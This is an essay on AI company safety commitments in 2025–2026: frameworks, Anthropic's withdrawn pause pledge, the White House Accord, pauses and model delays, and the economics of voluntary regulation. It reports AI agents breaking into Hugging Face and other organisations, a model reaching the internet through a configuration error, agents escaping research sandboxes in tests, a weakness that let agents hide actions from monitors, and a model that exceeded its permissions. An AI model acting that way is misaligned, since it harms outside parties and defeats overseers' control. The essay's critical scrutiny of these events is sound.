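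Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google told critics that the release had been experimental. But the public could already use the model, and calling the release experimental did not make a dangerous answer any less dangerous.

OpenAI had a better excuse when it released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Wang and colleagues explain that the 2023 promises originally covered only models more powerful than any then available. The White House later changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. OpenAI already had stronger models than GPT-4.1, so skipping the system card broke neither version. The promise was weak because it let a company release a model slightly below its best to millions of people without publishing a safety report.

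xAI's record is worse. It had only a draft framework ready for the Paris summit, said it would finish within three months, and took about six. In July 2025, before the final version appeared, it released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who advises xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published a model card in August, along with the final framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft had contained specific limits on what a model could do, Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them, and the final version left them out. It is possible that xAI had concluded the limits were badly chosen. But it removed them after its own model had passed them, and outsiders can't tell an honest correction from a convenient one unless the company explains itself.

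None of these lapses shows that a model was unsafe. But a missing report deprives the public of information. It is also some evidence of the company's priorities, because writing up tests it has already run costs little compared with training the model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of the safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined a series of safety levels, with stricter protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it became able to train a model before it had the protections for that model's level, except in an extreme emergency. This was one of the most expensive promises any AI company had made, because a pause might last months while competitors kept working.

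The policy did have some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of protection for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. About a week earlier, the company had narrowed the security rules for that level so that they no longer required it to stop theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process model weights. The change made the promise easier to keep just before it took effect, though perhaps nobody can stop such employees reliably.

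Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came into force on 24 February 2026 and removed the original promise to pause. Anthropic replaced the promise with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic no longer promises to pause when a rival is close behind and pausing could lose it the lead. What remains of its promise applies mostly when it is far enough ahead to stop for a while and still be first.

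Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the new version, defended it publicly. He argued that if one careful developer stopped while the rest continued, companies that cared less about safety would still release the dangerous models. He also thought that rigid rules written years in advance had fit the real risks badly. Critics answered that Anthropic had won trust by presenting the pause as a firm commitment, then abandoned it as its models came closer to the point where it might matter.

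The race models described earlier support Karnofsky's first argument, because in them restraint by one company does much less than a limit on all companies. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. It had hoped that other developers and governments would adopt similar rules, but by 2026 the White House opposed anything that might slow American companies down. That change was easy to imagine in 2023. If a company's promise to pause holds only as long as rivals also pause, the company should say so when it makes the promise.

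Anthropic withdrew its promise, and nobody has shown that it had already broken it by training a model when the old policy required a pause. The difference between withdrawing and breaking the promise is small for someone who had relied on it, such as a researcher who joined the company or a legislator who thought a law was unnecessary. Karnofsky may well be right that the new policy is better for the world, but the critics can still be right that a company's promise to make a very large sacrifice is unreliable as long as the company can rewrite it alone.

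Other frameworks have a similar weakness. SaferAI found that several developers measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. Under this rule, one company's careless release makes the next company's equally dangerous model acceptable, so standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise.

### The White House Accord

AI companies made their latest promises to President Trump on 29 September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had been among the six highest scorers on the 2023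 promises.

The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. It looks especially for hacking, biological and chemical threats, and for models that get into computer systems in ways nobody intended.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
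- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Banks and listed companies have long used this arrangement, and it is sensible because it puts bad news in front of people who don't have to meet a launch date. But the Accord is only "morally binding", in Trump's words. National Law Review points out that companies face no penalty for ignoring it and that no agency supervises it. The Accord also sets no qualifications for auditors, doesn't require anyone to publish an audit, and gives the committee no set procedure to follow if an auditor finds something serious. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies didn't agree on a single testing method and left standards to future meetings among themselves.

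Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is judging, or limit the audit to the safest parts of the system. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter rules about who may do them, but her objection is sound.

The White House has since added some dates. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and met the six signatories on 3 December. Reuters reports what they agreed, in the White House's words:

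| Deadline | What the companies are to do | How firmly the White House put it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for setting up internal controls | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

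The deadlines are an improvement on 2023, when most of the companies' promises had none. But a company can meet every deadline on this list without finishing an audit. By the end of January, it needs to have hired an auditor, written some standards and perhaps held a meeting. The weakest wording applies to the board committee, the part of the Accord most likely to stop a release.

In January, outsiders should be able to find out whether each company has hired an auditor and who it is. If a company refuses to name its auditor, the public can't tell whether it has complied. A name alone proves little, so it would be more convincing if the company also published the terms of the work: which models the auditor may examine, whether these include models used only internally, what else the company pays the auditor for, and whether the auditor can report a bad result to anyone outside. After that,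 the best evidence would be a bad result that became public, followed by a change such as a delayed release. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, so if a year of audits at six companies found no serious problem, the most likely explanation would be that the audits were weak.

Even full compliance would not prove that the Accord had changed much. Before signing it, Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to admit outside evaluators. Illinois already requires safety audits, and OpenAI's board set up a safety committee in 2024. Compliance by Meta and xAI would be more informative because they had promised less. xAI's framework scored only 5% on SaferAI's criteria for reducing risks. If xAI gives a demanding auditor real access this winter, that will be better evidence of the Accord's effect than Anthropic's compliance.

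The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later. The 2023 promises were also supposed to be temporary, but more than three years later, no comprehensive federal law has replaced them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that treating voluntary commitments as permanent could lead to a decade of them with no enforceable accountability. A president can more easily argue that a law can wait by citing a signed accord, and companies can do the same by citing their auditors.

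### Which promises do companies keep?

The promises differ in how precise they are, what they cost, whether they have a deadline and whether outsiders can check them.

| Promise | Precise? | Cost to the company | Deadline | Can outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (2023) | Fairly | Almost none, and it helps sales | None | Yes | All 16 companies did |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws (2023) | Yes | Small | None | Yes | Eight of 16 had shown nothing by the end of 2024 |
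| Protect model weights (2023) | No | High | None | Barely | 11 of 16 had shown nothing by the end of 2024 |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Yes | Small | February 2025 | Yes | 12 did, at least one of them late; at least six did not |
| Pause if protections aren't ready (Anthropic) | Fairly | Possibly enormous | None | Only in part | Anthropic withdrew it |
| Hire an outside auditor (Accord) | Only in part | Small | 31 December 2026 | Yes, if the company names it | Not yet due |

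Cost seems to matter most. Every company kept the promise that helped it sell, and the promise that could have cost the most ended before anyone could see whether Anthropic would keep it. But a low cost is not enough. Paying outsiders to find flaws is cheap and benefits the company, yet with no deadline and nobody checking, half of the signatories showed no sign of doing it for AI.

A deadline helps because people can see when a company misses it. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all finished their frameworks just before the Paris summit, where not having one would have been embarrassing. The six companies that published nothing faced no obvious consequences, which suggests that embarrassment mainly motivates companies that expect scrutiny.

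Outsiders can check a promise only if it is precise, and a precise security standard does the public little good if only the company knows whether it has met it. An auditor can't test whether a company has "advanced privacy", for example, because almost anything would count. The promise to protect model weights was vague, and outsiders couldn't check whether companies kept it. Two studies have examined what companies have written, but we still don't know how well most of them protect their models.

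This evidence covers only a handful of promises, and those that cost companies little to keep also tend to be the ones outsiders can check, so it can't show how much being cheap or being checkable each affects whether companies keep a promise. Voluntary programmes in older industries offer more cases.

Governments have begun to make some of these promises enforceable. California can now fine a large developer for violating its own safety framework, and regulators can sometimes treat a false safety claim as consumer deception. This encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to promise less. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and a lawyer reviewing a draft framework for that risk will change "will" to "may" where possible. A law that punishes broken promises therefore works much better if it also specifies what companies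 must promise.

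## Have AI companies given up revenue for safety when no law required it?

A company that avoids firm promises can still be careful in practice. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each paused some work or held back a model, citing safety. No law required this, although the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June. What a company does when a model is ready to train or sell is better evidence than its promises, if outsiders can find out what the delay cost and why it happened.

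### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its best models from running code or using internet tools inside its research systems, then decided job by job what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

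OpenAI's customers would hardly have noticed. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026). Later models were set back instead. OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays" to its research without giving a sum. It did estimate that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour, a lasting change, takes computing equal to roughly 20% of what those models use, or $200 million for every $1 billion of computing.

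The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

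OpenAI's autumn pause is over, though the company didn't announce this until 23 October. The day before, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

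Both pauses probably cost OpenAI some money in the short term, but it might well have paused even if it cared only about money, as an airline would ground its planes after a crash. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and a repeat could have brought lawsuits and frightened off investors while OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion. Both pauses also lasted about as long as urgent repairs might take. The monitoring is more informative because OpenAI keeps paying for it after training restarts. If OpenAI still spends that extra 20% in two years, when fewer people remember the Hugging Face incident, that will be much better evidence than either pause that it gives up money for safety.

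### Models that OpenAI and Meta held back

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. The rest of the model went on sale, so OpenAI gave up only what customers would have paid for the hacking tools. It planned to widen access to them later, so it may have postponed much of that revenue rather than lost it. The government had also threatened developers with export controls over the summer, so the limits could have been as much a concession to officials as a free choice.

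OpenAI then shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal. A bank wouldn't want a model like that either, so a purely commercial company might have made the same decision. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. By late October thezvi was looking ahead to version 6.2, so OpenAI may have skipped one version without falling a generation behind.

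Meta's restraint is the hardest to judge. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said this while suggesting that the industry didn't need a common slowdown, so he had a reason to present the delay as proof that companies can manage safety on their own. Outsiders also can't tell whether Meta delayed the model for safety or because it wasn't finished.

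### Anthropic's delays

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks. Like OpenAI, Anthropic stopped an activity that had just harmed other people. Hacking tests bring in no revenue, and the company could still train models in its safer environments. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

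Anthropic has a stronger claim to have made a sacrifice with Mythos, a model it held back from February to June 2026, before any of these break-ins became public. In an October post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, or about $2.7 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If an earlier release would have raised that by a tenth, which is only a guess to illustrate the possible scale, the four-month delay cost about $1.1 billion.

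Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed Anthropic's actions that seemed to contradict its talk of safety, such as $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on speeding up its own research. Besides Mythos, Amodei cited strong filters against biological misuse and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies as choices that he said had cost the company a lot. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

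For Mythos, one such consideration could have been a shortage of computing power. Anthropic began signing large agreements with SpaceX for more computing power in May, and a company that can't serve a popular model to everyone loses less by holding it back. This is speculation, and a shortage wouldn't explain the biological filters, which probably turn away some legitimate biologists for as long as they stay in place.

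In its latest delay, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so the delay went beyond what it had promised.

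Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if its protections aren't good enough by January.

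Tech Trenches is unimpressed by the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. New versions of the company's Fable and Mythos models came out on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the products that bring in money this quarter arrived on time. However, Anthropic is holding back the general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought.

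The prospectus is better evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk. In it, Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining a model for more than a month. The company also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It predicted this disadvantage before anyone praised the delay, although a prospectus lists almost everything that could go wrong.

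Anthropic also had private reasons to wait. Model weights are among its most valuable property, and it has warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit. It also expected SpaceX to finish delivering its new computing capacity in December, just before the new start date. The delay may still have cost Anthropic revenue, because at least one rival wasn't waiting. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The pretraining delay and the hold on Mythos are the best candidates of 2026 for a real sacrifice, but outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up in either case.

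### Before or after an incident

| Restraint | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Its judgement that the model was too dangerous for the public | About four months |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic halts hacking tests and riskier training | Break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks |
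| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities | Evidence of what the model could do | No fixed end |
| OpenAI pauses training again | A research model reaches the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | No fixed end |
| Meta delays a Muse model | "Safety and security concerns" | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Its judgement that its protections weren't ready | At least six weeks |

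Three of the eight cases followed an incident involving the company's own models, and four followed a test result or a judgement about what might happen. The dates weaken the evidence of foresight, because only the hold on Mythos clearly began before the Hugging Face attack in July. Six of the other cases came after the attack, and the timing of Meta's is unclear.

The attack may have taught executives something new about their own models. But it also made lawsuits and new laws more likely, which would have given a company reason to be more careful even if it had learned nothing, and the dates don't show which explanation is right.

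### Amodei's plan and who accepted it

Anthropic first offered to slow down in June, when it said that the world should have the option of a pause, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries stopped on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. Its reason, quoted by Olson and Schechner, was that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". It also pointed out that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that a joint pause would need a way to check that rivals had stopped, an agreed threshold and somebody with the authority to call it, and that none of these existed. That week OpenAI instead said that democratic governments should make the rules, not companies acting alone, The Inquirer (2026) reported.

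By September Amodei wanted to start sooner. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices and can report incidents.
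2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need the government's help, because the law restricts what competitors can agree on.
3. Democratic governments seek a deal with authoritarian ones, above all China, while keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands.

Anthropic committed only to the first of the plan's three steps, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Zuckerberg saw no need for companies to slow down together, and Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global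 Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Even the first step was smaller than it sounded. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. METR had also been working inside Anthropic since 12 August, a month before Amodei made his pledge, so the pledge may have mostly extended an existing arrangement.

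### Why a company may want a slowdown but not start one

Suppose Larch, the invented developer, has one rival, Alder. If both race, each makes $8 billion a year after allowing for the cost of accidents. If both slow down, accidents are rarer and each makes $9 billion. If Larch slows down alone, its customers leave for Alder and it makes $5 billion. If it races while Alder slows down, it takes Alder's customers and makes $12 billion.

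Larch earns more by racing whether or not Alder does, and the same is true of Alder. So both race, and each earns $1 billion a year less than it would if a law slowed them both. Larch's managers could sincerely campaign for that law even if they cared only about money, and they wouldn't be hypocrites for refusing to slow down alone. The race models described earlier produce the same result under more realistic assumptions.

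An offer to slow down if everyone else does is therefore weak evidence that a company would act against its interests. Amodei himself argues that coordination would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". His offer suggests that Anthropic sees the race as dangerous or as bad for the company, because a company that expected to win safely would have little reason to want a slower race.

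A slowdown may not reduce revenue for the company that is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. If everyone moves at half speed, a rival three months behind needs six months to reach where the leader is today, so the leader can sell the best model for longer.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, calls for a law to stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement. The law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. This rule would most disadvantage companies that already rely heavily on their own models for research, including Anthropic. If Anthropic supported the rule while its rivals relied less on their own models, its support would be hard to explain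 by profit alone.

For now, Anthropic is experimenting alone with a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait it wants the law to require of everyone.

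## Why would a firm volunteer for a cost it could refuse?

Anthropic waits 14 days voluntarily, and six companies signed the White House Accord without being required to. Economists who study pollution explain such behaviour as self-interest, in which a firm that expects a law accepts a modest sacrifice now to avoid a large one later. Most of their work is about factories, but the same reasoning applies to any firm that a government might regulate.

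### What a firm will pay to avoid a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a polluter that can make a deal with a regulator or refuse and risk a law. Call the chance of the law p and its cost to the firm Cr. A firm that refuses pays Cr with probability p and nothing otherwise, so refusing costs it p·Cr on average. A firm that agrees pays the cost of its promise, Cv, for certain, and the government drops the bill. A firm that cares only about its average cost therefore agrees if

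Cv ≤ p·Cr

Suppose Congress is debating a bill that would cost Larch, the invented AI developer, $100 million a year. Larch's managers will offer up to $30 million a year to have the bill dropped if they think it has a 30% chance of passing, but no more than $10 million if they think the chance is 10%. A senator can therefore get a better offer without changing the bill, just by lining up more votes for it, and a president who promises a veto makes the offer worse.

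Segerson and Miceli (1997) found in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* that a single firm and a regulator can always reach a deal that suits them both. The firm generally does more as the threat of regulation grows. If the threat is large enough, the firm may, but won't necessarily, do as much as would be ideal for society.

Officials can gain by settling for less than the law they wanted, because a firm does the cheapest things first, and the first half of the work usually costs much less than half of the total. Suppose the bill would make Larch take ten units of precaution, and the cost in millions of dollars is the square of the number of units. Ten units would cost $100 million, but Larch could take almost five and a half for $30 million. A 30% chance of the law is worth only three units on average, so officials do better if they get five for certain, and they don't have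 to pass a bill.

*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) proves the same thing more generally, for a regulator who wants what is best for society and a firm that keeps its word. Larch would rather take two units than five, and the outcome depends on which side bargains better.

### Promises that make a law less likely

So far p has been fixed, but a promise can change it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that campaigning for a law is expensive. If a firm has already dealt with part of the problem, the law's supporters have less to gain by winning and may decide not to campaign. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, officials likewise put less effort into getting a bill through when a firm has already done more, so p falls.

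Suppose Larch spends $20 million on a public promise, with no deal in return, and this cuts the bill's chance from 30% to 5%. Its expected cost from the law falls from $30 million to $5 million. It has spent $20 million to save $25 million, and is $5 million better off. If p₀ is the chance of a law without the promise and p₁ the chance with it, the promise pays when

Cv ≤ (p₀ − p₁)·Cr

The earlier condition is the special case in which the promise kills the bill completely.

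Whether the public gains depends on how Larch spends the $20 million. In this example, the law would prevent $200 million of harm a year, and Larch's promise would add nothing to that if the law passed anyway. Larch could spend the money on outside tests that prevent $80 million of harm, or on glossy reports and a conference that prevent $10 million.

| What Larch does | Larch's expected cost | Harm prevented, on average |
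|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 million | $60 million |
| Promises outside tests | $25 million | $86 million |
| Promises reports and a conference | $25 million | $19.5 million |

Larch saves $5 million with either promise because its saving depends only on the promise's effect on the bill. The public is better off with the tests than with a 30% chance of the law, but much worse off with the conference.

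The public does have some protection, because campaigners can always go back to fighting for the law. If they judge a firm's promise correctly, they will give up the fight only when the promise leaves them at least as well off. The conference helps Larch only if people mistake it for something like the tests. That mistake is more likely with AI than with smoke, since hardly anyone outside a developer can tell how much harm a test prevents. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* similarly accepts that voluntary action can be cheaper than law, but warns that the benefit may be smaller and depends on the firm doing something real.

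*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm, a regulator and activists who can start a boycott. In this model, letting the firm regulate itself saves administrative costs but causes delays. If there is no regulator, the firm would be better off if it couldn't regulate itself, because activists keep up a boycott to make it do so. If there is a regulator, the firm benefits from being able to regulate itself because it can use this to head off public rules.

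Fleckinger and Glachant found a less obvious danger. A firm's small early step can reduce what officials get from a later deal. Suppose officials were about to negotiate with Larch and could have got up to $30 million of precautions. Before the talks, Larch spends $5 million on a voluntary measure, and officials lose enough interest for p to fall to 15%. Refusing a deal now costs Larch 0.15 × $100 million plus 0.85 × $5 million, or about $19 million, so that is the most officials can get, including the $5 million. In the model, the early step makes society worse off if officials can negotiate, but better off if they can only propose a law.

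I wouldn't put much weight on either result alone, because small changes to the model alter both. If officials can affect how strict a law is but not its chance of passing, the early step makes no difference to welfare. Fleckinger and Glachant also point to a 2003 model by Lyon and Maxwell in which the government tries to pass a law before it offers a voluntary deal, and the early step helps society.

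### Free riders and fading threats

A law on frontier AI would bind every large developer, so a promise that makes the law less likely also helps firms that promised nothing. Suppose five developers like Larch would each face a $100 million cost if a bill passed, and each can cut its chance of passing by five percentage points by spending $20 million on a promise. Each promise saves the five firms an expected $25 million in total, but only $5 million of that goes to the firm that paid. All five would gain if they all promised, but none will promise alone. Segerson and Miceli conclude that free riding can make an agreement less likely.

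A senator can get around this by setting a minimum number of signatories. Suppose she says she will let the bill's chance drop to 5% if at least four of the five firms sign, and will otherwise keep pushing it. Once four have signed, each of them faces an expected cost of $25 million if it stays in and $30 million if it leaves and the deal collapses, so they stay. The fifth firm doesn't pay for a promise, so its expected cost is only $5 million. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found a similar result in a model where an industry must meet a joint pollution target or face a tax. Some firms still have reason to take part even though others free-ride. It is hard to get four firms to sign, though, because each would rather stay out while the others do.

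The other weakness is that the threat of the bill can fade. If an election cuts its chance of passing from 30% to 10%, a deal that was a bargain at $20 million a year now costs Larch twice what it expects to lose from the bill. Larch might still keep the deal if leaving would anger Congress and raise the bill's chances again. More likely, it would keep the promise in name and quietly spend less on it. Larch will probably keep using a machine it has already paid for, but yearly payments to outside testers are easy to cut.

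Voluntary agreements are usually not legally binding. Glachant (2004) models such an agreement with a polluter that also lobbies Congress. In the model, the agreement never reaches the ideal level of protection, but it sometimes protects more than legislation would, because lobbying weakens legislation too. A fair comparison is therefore between an agreement the firm may not fully keep and the law Congress would actually pass, which may be much weaker than the bill first introduced.

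### Do firms respond to the threat?

The theory predicts that firms will do more voluntarily when a law looks more likely. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of toxic chemicals. They couldn't measure the chance of a future law directly, so they used membership in conservation groups as a stand-in, reasoning that more members mean more political pressure. Where membership rose, firms cut their toxic releases.

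This fits the theory, but it also fits others. A chemical company in an area where many people belong to conservation groups might clean up because it feared boycotts or lawsuits, or couldn't recruit engineers, without considering what Congress might do. Its managers may also have belonged to these groups and wanted to clean up for their own reasons.

A study summarised in Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* found that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation led to significant cuts. If that is right, a government loses more than it gains by giving up the threat in return for voluntary commitments.

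### Do promises weaken support for a law?

The theory also needs promises to reduce p, which depends on how people react. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, whose views all affect whether a law passes. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less keen on strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

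Activists and officials reacted this way, which is striking because they know more about the subject than most voters and should be harder to placate. And because these were experiments, they avoid the problem with the toxic-release data, where several causes move together. But in a real political fight, unlike in a survey, somebody would tell voters that the programme was feeble, and that might undo some of the effect. An official's answer to a questionnaire is also weak evidence of how Congress would vote, so we can infer from the experiments which way p moves but not how far.

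The direction of the effect isn't certain either. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which companies' announcements of changes to their practices could increase public support for a law requiring the same practices. The effect varied with people's politics. One plausible reason is that a company that spends money on a problem admits that the problem exists and shows that the solution is affordable, which makes it harder to argue that a law would ruin the industry.

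In California, AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks did not prevent SB 53, which made them compulsory. But a promise can save a firm money even if the law passes, provided it makes the law less costly. If Larch's promise persuades legislators to write a bill that costs it $40 million instead of $100 million, and the bill's chance of passing stays at 30%, Larch saves $18 million on average. Anyone looking only for bills that failed would miss this saving.

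### Other reasons to volunteer

Fear of a new law is one of several reasons a firm might go beyond what the law requires. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, calls the sudden popularity of voluntary environmental protection strange, "if not downright suspicious", but takes seriously the idea that some of it pays for itself. Pollution can be a sign of waste, so a factory that looks for ways to pollute less may find ways to spend less. If a measure saves money in this way, the firm should keep it long after the threat of a law has gone.

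Companies themselves tend to prefer reputation as the explanation. Fleckinger and Glachant list theories in which firms go green to please customers, motivate staff or attract investors. The evidence that customers reward such behavior is weak. In a 2019 article for Stanford's business school, one of the researchers behind the survey experiments cites findings that shoppers care about price and not much about corporate responsibility. This may be less true of the large businesses that buy AI models.

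Regulators can also reward volunteers under existing laws. Innes and Sam (2008) describe two programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In one, the agency said that joining would earn a company no relief from normal enforcement. A later one, Performance Track, offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of their water permits. A firm that expects a reward worth R will pay up to p·Cr + R, so it may volunteer even when p is zero.

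Managers' values are the hardest of these to test, because a manager who cares about strangers and one who fears Congress may sign the same promise, and both will say they care. One sign is whether the manager keeps the promise after the threat has passed. Another might be which measures the manager chooses, because someone who wants to prevent harm will pick the outside tests over the conference even if both are equally likely to stop the bill.

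Fleckinger and Glachant separate the threat from these other reasons by counting only what a firm does past the point where it has done everything that pays for itself. Nobody knows where that point is for real companies.

### The threat facing AI companies

When the six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026, a strict federal law was unlikely because Trump could veto it. The theory predicts that companies in that position will make undemanding promises, and the Accord required little of them. But companies that only wanted good press would also have signed an undemanding agreement, so the Accord is weak evidence for the theory.

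It isn't clear that Congress was the threat the firms had in mind. Trump would have opposed strict rules without the Accord, so signing it could hardly have made a federal law much less likely while he was president. But he could hurt the firms in other ways, such as with the export controls his administration had used against Anthropic, and they may have signed to stay on good terms with the White House.

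If the companies did hope to calm the public, their effort was incomplete because Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect when a whole industry joined.

The Democrats' victories in November probably raised the chance of a law, though more for the period after Trump leaves office in January 2029 than for the next two years. Cr may have changed too. A federal law that overrode state laws could have saved developers money, which would have left them no reason to pay to prevent it. Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would not bring that saving. If the theory is right, developers should offer more in 2027 if her bill advances and less if it stalls. It would be hard to explain this way why a developer made its most expensive promise after the bill had died.

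## Have government-brokered voluntary programmes worked in other industries?

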